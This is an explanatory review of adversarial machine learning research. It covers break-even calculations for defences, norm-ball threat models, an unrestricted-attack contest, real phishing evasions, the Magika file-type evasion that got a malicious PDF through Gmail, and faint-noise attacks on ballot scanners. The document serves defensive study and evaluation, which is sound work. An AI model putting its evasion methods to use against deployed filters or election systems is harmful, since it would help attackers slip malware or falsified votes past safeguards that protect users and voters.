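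In his lecture he described how he would choose between two models with the same volume of errors. He would prefer, for example, one that is less confident when it is wrong, one with some randomness so that it does not repeat the same mistake on the same input, or one whose mistakes are worth less to an attacker.

The disagreement matters when a defence removes errors that are easy to compute but adds ordinary ones. Goodfellow proposed to settle such cases by estimating the conditions in which the model will be used. Let q be the share of inputs that come from an attacker. A model with accuracy c on clean inputs and a on attacked inputs is right on this share of all inputs:

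(1 − q)c + qa

Write c₀ and a₀ for the undefended model and c₁ and a₁ for the defended one. Setting the two totals equal and solving for q gives the break-even share:

q = (c₀ − c₁) / [(c₀ − c₁) + (a₁ − a₀)]

The numerator is the accuracy the defence loses on clean inputs, and the denominator is that loss plus the accuracy it gains on attacked inputs. The defence is worth having if attackers supply more than this share of the inputs.

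Gilmer and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with a plot from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), a defence paper by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, who trained an ImageNet classifier on clean and attacked images and added a penalty whenever its logits differed between the two versions of an image. Logits are the scores a network computes for each label before turning them into probabilities. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 to produce a chosen wrong label, the defended model was 27.9% accurate, compared with 0.7% for an ordinarily trained model. Its accuracy on clean images dipped to 72%.

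The break-even share in the plot was 7.1%. Since the gain under attack was 27.2 points, this implies a loss of about 2.1 points on clean images (2.1 / (2.1 + 27.2) ≈ 0.07). The plot also included a model with adversarial training but no penalty on the logits. It did better than the paired model on clean images and better than the undefended model under attack, but it was not the best of the three at any value of q.

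Goodfellow acknowledged two simplifications in the calculation, which treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that attackers appear equally often whichever model is in use. He also warned that measured accuracy under attack is usually an upper bound because a smarter attack could reduce it, as soon happened with his own example.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the defence again in the month the review appeared. Kannan and colleagues had used at most 10 steps of gradient search. Engstrom and colleagues used up to 1,000, and accuracy fell from 27.9% to 0.6%. The attack produced the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. The defence slowed the search but did not remove the errors. At this size of perturbation, the defended and undefended networks both had roughly 0% accuracy.

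This removes the case for the defence. Even if the undefended network's accuracy under the stronger attack is zero, the defence gains only 0.6 points, and the break-even share of attacks rises from 7.1% to about 78%. If the undefended network keeps its 0.7% accuracy, the defence gains nothing and no share of attacks justifies it. Engstrom and colleagues tested the models released with the code, and Kannan and colleagues replied that the figures in their own paper came from other, unreleased models. The formula remains sound, but the reliability of its result depends on the attack used to measure a₁.

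### Recommendations and the case for the norm ball

Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers who give security as their motive to name at least one real system that fits their threat model, and preferably to secure one. They pointed to a spam filter by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, which was imperfect but was designed to resist the deliberate misspellings that spammers were using at the time. If a defence raises test error, its designers should explain why the application can tolerate the increase. They should also consider protection outside the classifier. For example, a voice assistant can notify its owner of each command, and a website can ban a user at the first attempt to upload a prohibited picture.

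For evaluation, Gilmer and colleagues proposed listing families of changes that preserve content, such as rotations, added lines and altered backgrounds. Researchers would train on some families and test on the others, to imitate an attacker whose methods the defender has not foreseen. The test samples changes at random, so it does not rely on a worst-case search that may fail unnoticed. It is also a weaker test, since random changes do less damage than designed ones. Gilmer and colleagues presented it as more reliable but still limited.

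They also named a warning sign, "hardness inversion", which occurs when a defence appears to do better against a strictly stronger attacker than against a weaker one. For example, a paper might report higher accuracy against attackers who know the whole model than against attackers who can only query it. These results cannot reflect the defence's true robustness, because the stronger attacker could copy the weaker one. The stronger attack probably got stuck in its search.

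Carlini and colleagues included similar checks in their February 2019 evaluation guide. Attacks with many steps should succeed more often than attacks with one step, larger permitted changes should cause more errors, and very large changes should reduce accuracy to guessing level. They also told researchers who cite security to model a realistic adversary. For general defences, they recommended tests with rotations, common corruptions and Gaussian noise, and took the noise test from the work of Ford and colleagues.

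The guide also contains the fullest defence of norm-ball research. Its nine co-authors included Goodfellow, Papernot and Mądry as well as Carlini and Athalye. They accepted that the norm ball is "highly limited" and does not match real threats well, and cited the Gilmer review in support. But they thought a model that fails within the ball would almost certainly also fail against more realistic attackers, so testing within it is a useful exercise that can be scored precisely.

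This inference is strongest when the attacker can edit the pixels directly, because any reasonable limit on content also permits tiny changes. It is weaker for a physical object such as a road sign, because the attacker does not control exactly what the camera records. The reverse inference does not hold, since a model that withstands attacks within the ball may still fail outside it, as the MNIST model did when only the background changed.

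Carlini and colleagues gave two reasons, neither involving an attacker, to study worst cases. The first is that a deliberate search may find rare failures that random testing would probably miss. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. The second is to measure how far machines are from human perception, since small changes that ruin a model's accuracy leave people's judgement mostly intact. In a footnote to the review, Goodfellow likewise defended small-perturbation research as basic science. His co-authors did not object to such motives, and the review ends by suggesting that researchers present this work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security.

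### The standard rules in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the standard rules. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, described the l_p norm as one of the most commonly used threat models. They proposed a replacement that gives more weight to changes towards images of another class, so heavy blur can count as a smaller threat than an equally large change that turns one object into another. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, noted that others have questioned the norm ball as a security model, but kept it as a convention that makes results comparable.

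New defences follow the same practice. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests its defence against an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen also used norm-ball attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026). Part of their motive is one that Gilmer and colleagues had recommended, because they treat robustness as a condition for interpretable models, but they also call small perturbations a security flaw.

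RobustBench, the main public ranking, scores models with a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The best CIFAR-10 model at the 8/255 limit is 75.28% accurate under attack, up from the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017. That model uses a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which blocks small variations inside a trained network by replacing values close to their average with the average itself.

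Progress has slowed, and a perfect score may be impossible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that current methods will level off near 90%, however much computing power researchers use. People also score about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one in ten no longer fits its original label.

Robust models also still lose accuracy on clean images, a problem that Gilmer and colleagues criticised. Bunzel found that robust CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 limit were on average 7.6 points less accurate on these images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The top-ranked robust model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, while the best ordinary classifier of any design classifies 99.5% correctly. A test set attack would therefore need about 16 attempts on average against the robust model and about 200 against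 the ordinary one.

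## Evidence from an open contest, real attackers and deployed systems

In their 2018 review, Gilmer and colleagues argued mostly from imagined attackers. A more direct test of their argument would be a contest that let people attack a model however they liked, or records of attacks on deployed systems. Google Brain planned such a contest, and other researchers later collected some of these records.

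### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and Olsson announced the contest in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (2018), two months after the review appeared. Their goal was a classifier that is never confidently wrong.

The task was to tell birds from bicycles. Brown and colleagues chose it because people find it easy and models can get every ordinary test picture right, but a program written without machine learning probably could not do it. A picture counted only if at least three human judges all agreed on its label. The picture had to show a complete, unobstructed, real bird or bicycle, which ruled out toys, drawings and a bird riding a bicycle. Because the judges supplied the label, attackers did not have to stay within a norm ball and could submit any photograph, 3D rendering or computer-generated picture.

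A classifier could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain, and abstaining on an attacker's picture carried no penalty. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the organisers required correct answers on 80% of a private set of clean pictures and allowed abstentions on the rest. Attackers would get the full code and the trained model, and a single confident error on a valid picture would break the defence. The organisers had not yet set the amount of prize money. Half of it would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days after the organisers put a bounty on it, and the other half would go to attackers.

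Brown and colleagues also calculated how small a share of all possible images the usual rules allow. If an attacker may change each pixel by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 32 of the 256 values are available, or one in eight. An image 229 pixels square has 52,441 pixels, so at one value per pixel the attacker can reach (1/8)^52,441 of all possible images from it. The images reachable from all 40,152 images in an ImageNet test set make up less than one in 10^47,000. (The paper prints 10^4494, which does not follow from its own formula.) This comparison exaggerates how much freedom an attacker gains without the limit, because nearly all possible images are meaningless static that the judges would reject.

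The organisers held a warm-up with three fixed attacks before the contest. Two of the attacks changed pixels within a norm ball, and the third rotated and shifted the image. The organisers scored each model on the 80% of images about which it was most confident (80% coverage).

| Model | Clean images | Rotation and shift | l_∞ attack | l_2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain baseline, trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
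| Google Brain baseline, trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Zhang and Li, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect score in the warm-up is weak evidence of robustness, as Brown and colleagues had warned. They built a deliberately worthless defence that added random noise to each image and reported only the top label, without a confidence score. It completely stopped both pixel attacks, but it did so by hiding the model's errors without removing them, the kind of trick Athalye and colleagues had exposed. The December 2019 entry may have been far better, but three fixed attacks could not show how it would do against people free to try anything.

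The organisers then wrote that they were checking the entry and preparing to launch the full contest, but no record has been found that it opened.

### What attackers do

The review contains one field observation. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for the tag #NotHotDog and found people who had fooled the Not Hotdog phone app with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. But these people were playing with a toy app, and because users tend to post their successes, the sample is selected and doesn't show how often attempts failed.

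Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, studied attackers with money at stake. They searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They also examined the logs of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers and sends pages with uncertain results to human analysts.

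In July 2022 it flagged 9,174 such pages among those imitating the 40 most targeted sites. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them, until they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples. The tricks were simple. The phishers had restyled the company's name in 25 cases, blurred the logo in 23, cropped images in 20, and left the name out in 16. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to defeat software that reads text in images.

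Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers were unlikely to have used gradient computations to make these pages, but accepted that only the attackers could confirm this. The method also favours crude attacks, because the analysts received only pages that left the detector unsure. A page designed well enough for the detector to confidently classify it as harmless would have been left out. An imperceptible change would also be hard to spot in a screenshot. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent.

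Later statements add little. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade network intrusion detection, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and reports no new search for such evidence.

Apruzzese's team, which included a Meta employee, also described how Facebook fights spam. The company first checks whether a script is performing the action, then whether the account is fake or stolen, then whether its behaviour looks abnormal, and only then uses a classifier to judge the content itself. A spammer whose post disappears usually cannot tell which check caught it. Most academic attacks assume that the attacker can query a single classifier and see its answer, so they leave out most of the checks a spammer has to get past.

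Researchers often measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, but a 2021 competition suggests that this can be misleading. Contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners used 320 queries, but they were two people with extensive expertise and made their last submission on day 42. A one-person team finished on day 12 with 608 queries. Another team made 9,982 queries, probably with an automated method that took little human effort.

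Research had not moved far towards such settings. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 63% reported tests on images, 5% covered malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and 20% reported experiments on real systems.

### How much access outsiders have

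In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked people who build AI systems what outsiders could do to those systems. Of the 271 respondents, 34.6% said that outsiders could submit inputs, and 4.1% said that outsiders could also inspect the model, as a white-box attack requires.

The survey also compared respondents' query limits with the number of queries that published black-box attacks need. Of 11 attacks, eight needed between 100 and 1,000. Only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. Another 36.5% allowed no queries, about 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and about the same share set no limit.

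The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more. The higher categories add up to about 24% of respondents. Attacks designed on a substitute model may need no queries. The respondents were recruited through social media and professional networks, and about a fifth did not answer the question on queries. The figures also describe what outsiders could do rather than recorded attacks. Still, they indicate that the white-box attacker assumed in most defence papers is uncommon outside research.

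If attacks are rare, a robust model may cause more errors than it prevents. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) compared these errors with a calculation much like Goodfellow's break-even share. They assumed that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds and that attacks don't raise a robust model's error rate. If 1% of inputs are attacks and the ordinary model is 95% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy is 94.05%, so the robust model must be at least that accurate to be worth using. They added that robust training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and advised most companies against it.

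That advice depends on how much harm an error does. In Bunzel's 2026 comparison, the best robust CIFAR-10 model was 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model, but 75.28% accurate under attack. If the ordinary model fails under every attack and all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is the better choice once attacks exceed 5.9 / (5.9 + 75.28), or about 7% of inputs. If an error on an attacker's input does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.8%. Raff and colleagues acknowledged that the harm can differ this much. For instance, a borrower approved by mistake may repay the loan, but a fraudster may move the money out of reach.

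### A malware filter where the gradient was the easier route

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) accepted that computing an adversarial example is rarely an attacker's easiest option, but found an exception in Gmail. Google cannot run its most thorough malware scanners on every attachment, so a small neural network called Magika helps identify each file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner specialised for that type. An attacker who makes Magika mistake a PDF for something else can avoid the PDF scanner, which is much harder to fool than Magika.

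Google had published Magika, and the production system used the same parameters, so the researchers had white-box access. They worked on seven common file types and changed only bytes that did not affect how the files functioned. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and with more changes they always succeeded. With Google's permission, they also sent one malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, and it was delivered. This was the only test of the whole filter, and the PDF also had to get past other file-type checks.

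The file only has to keep working, as in the 2018 review's malware scenario, so real attackers aren't limited by the number of bytes they change. Nasr and colleagues counted changed bytes only to measure how difficult the attack was and to compare defences.

Keeping the parameters secret gave only partial protection. When the researchers designed attacks on a copy of Magika that they had retrained from a different random start, changing 10 bytes fooled the target 35% of the time, compared with 90% for a direct attack. Designing the changes against several copies at once recovered much of the difference. The researchers then developed a stronger defence, which Google put into use. A well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to defeat it 20% of the time. The researchers aimed only to ensure that Magika was no longer the weakest part of the filter, rather than to eliminate adversarial examples.

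Real attackers usually have easier options than computing gradients, but the study shows that a gradient attack can be easier when a small, public model controls access to stronger defences. However, Nasr and colleagues carried out the attack themselves and reported no criminal who had used it.

### Cases where somebody must not notice

None of this evidence is relevant to the review's narrower claim that no compelling real case requires an imperceptible change to an input the attacker did not choose. Three later candidates come closer to being such a case.

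The first is software that blocks online advertisements by recognising what they look like. Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in *AdVersarial* (2018) that perturbed advertisements could evade it. Visitors to the website must not notice the change, or at least it must not spoil the page. A publisher could instead redesign the advertisement or turn away visitors who use a blocker, but it may lose readers or advertisers by doing so. A small perturbation is therefore attractive, although a visible one that looked acceptable would work just as well.

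Artists have a similar reason to keep changes small. Tools such as Glaze, from the University of Chicago, slightly alter a picture before the artist posts it, to make it harder for an image generator trained on it to copy the artist's style. Viewers should not notice the changes, or should not mind them. A large watermark or a low-resolution copy would be simpler but spoil the work the artist wants to show. The case fits the review's scenario only loosely, because artists choose their own pictures, can decide how much visible change to accept, and aim to disrupt a model's training.

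Ballot scanning best fits the threat model in which an attacker makes imperceptible changes to an input they did not choose. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) imagined an attacker who controls a ballot printer and adds faint noise to the empty bubble beside candidate A's name. The attacker cannot choose what a blank ballot looks like, and voters must not notice the tampering. A panel of six US election security experts examined printed samples and decided by majority vote how much noise counted as imperceptible.

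If the classifier reads the noisy bubble as filled, a voter who leaves the race blank gives A a vote. A voter who chooses B appears to have marked both candidates, and in the worst case officials discard the ballot. A's own voters are unaffected. Let p_B be B's share of the ballots and Δ be B's lead over A, also as a share. Tampering with a fraction p of the ballots reduces the expected lead to

Δ − p(1 + Δ − p_B)

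Suppose B has 50% of the ballots, A has 48% and 2% are blank. B's lead disappears when p = 0.02 / 0.52, so the attacker must tamper with about 3.8% of the ballots, and somewhat more to be confident of winning. This assumes the noise always works.

In practice it often did not. Kamal and colleagues printed and scanned 144,000 attacked bubbles across four models and a range of noise levels. Before printing, noise within the panel's limits reduced two of the models to 0% accuracy. After printing, the most effective attack left those two at 70.8% and 97.1%. The other two models fell to 50.1% and 55.2%. Half the bubbles in the test were blank and half filled, so a score near 50% can mean the model reads every blank bubble as filled.

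Kamal and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the model, because US standards forbid manufacturers from keeping voting-machine specifications proprietary. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption but kept the panel's judgement of what is imperceptible. Most of their attacks were much weaker in print. One reduced a model to 0.4% accuracy on the computer, but the model read every printed bubble correctly. The main exception was noise designed on a substitute model, which in its most effective form left the eight models between 52.2% and 93.4% accurate on printed bubbles.

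Someone who controls a ballot printer might have easier options, such as misprinting the layout or adding specks that voters would notice but take for a printing flaw. Kamal and colleagues did not weigh such options in their main text. A hand count would also expose the fraud, since people would still see the noisy bubbles as empty. The target is hypothetical for now. Acharya and colleagues noted that US elections have not fully adopted machine learning, and described their work as forward-looking. The ballot studies therefore provide a motive for imperceptible changes that the 2018 review did not find, but not yet the deployed system it called for.

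### Language models

People who attack language models can usually write whatever text they like, and its distance from some original text does not matter to them. That distance is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence. These attackers resemble the spammers and phone thieves of the 2018 review more than the attacker in the standard rules, who is limited to small perturbations.

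Javier Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that problems with more realistic rules are harder to define, solve and evaluate than norm-ball problems. A program can score an attack within a norm ball, but people may disagree about whether a language model's answer is harmful, and no simple formula describes everything an attacker might write. Rando and colleagues warned that another decade of work might not bring meaningful progress on these problems.

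Brown and colleagues had avoided part of this difficulty by choosing a task on which human judges could all agree. Few requests to a language model are as clear-cut as a picture of a bird or a bicycle.
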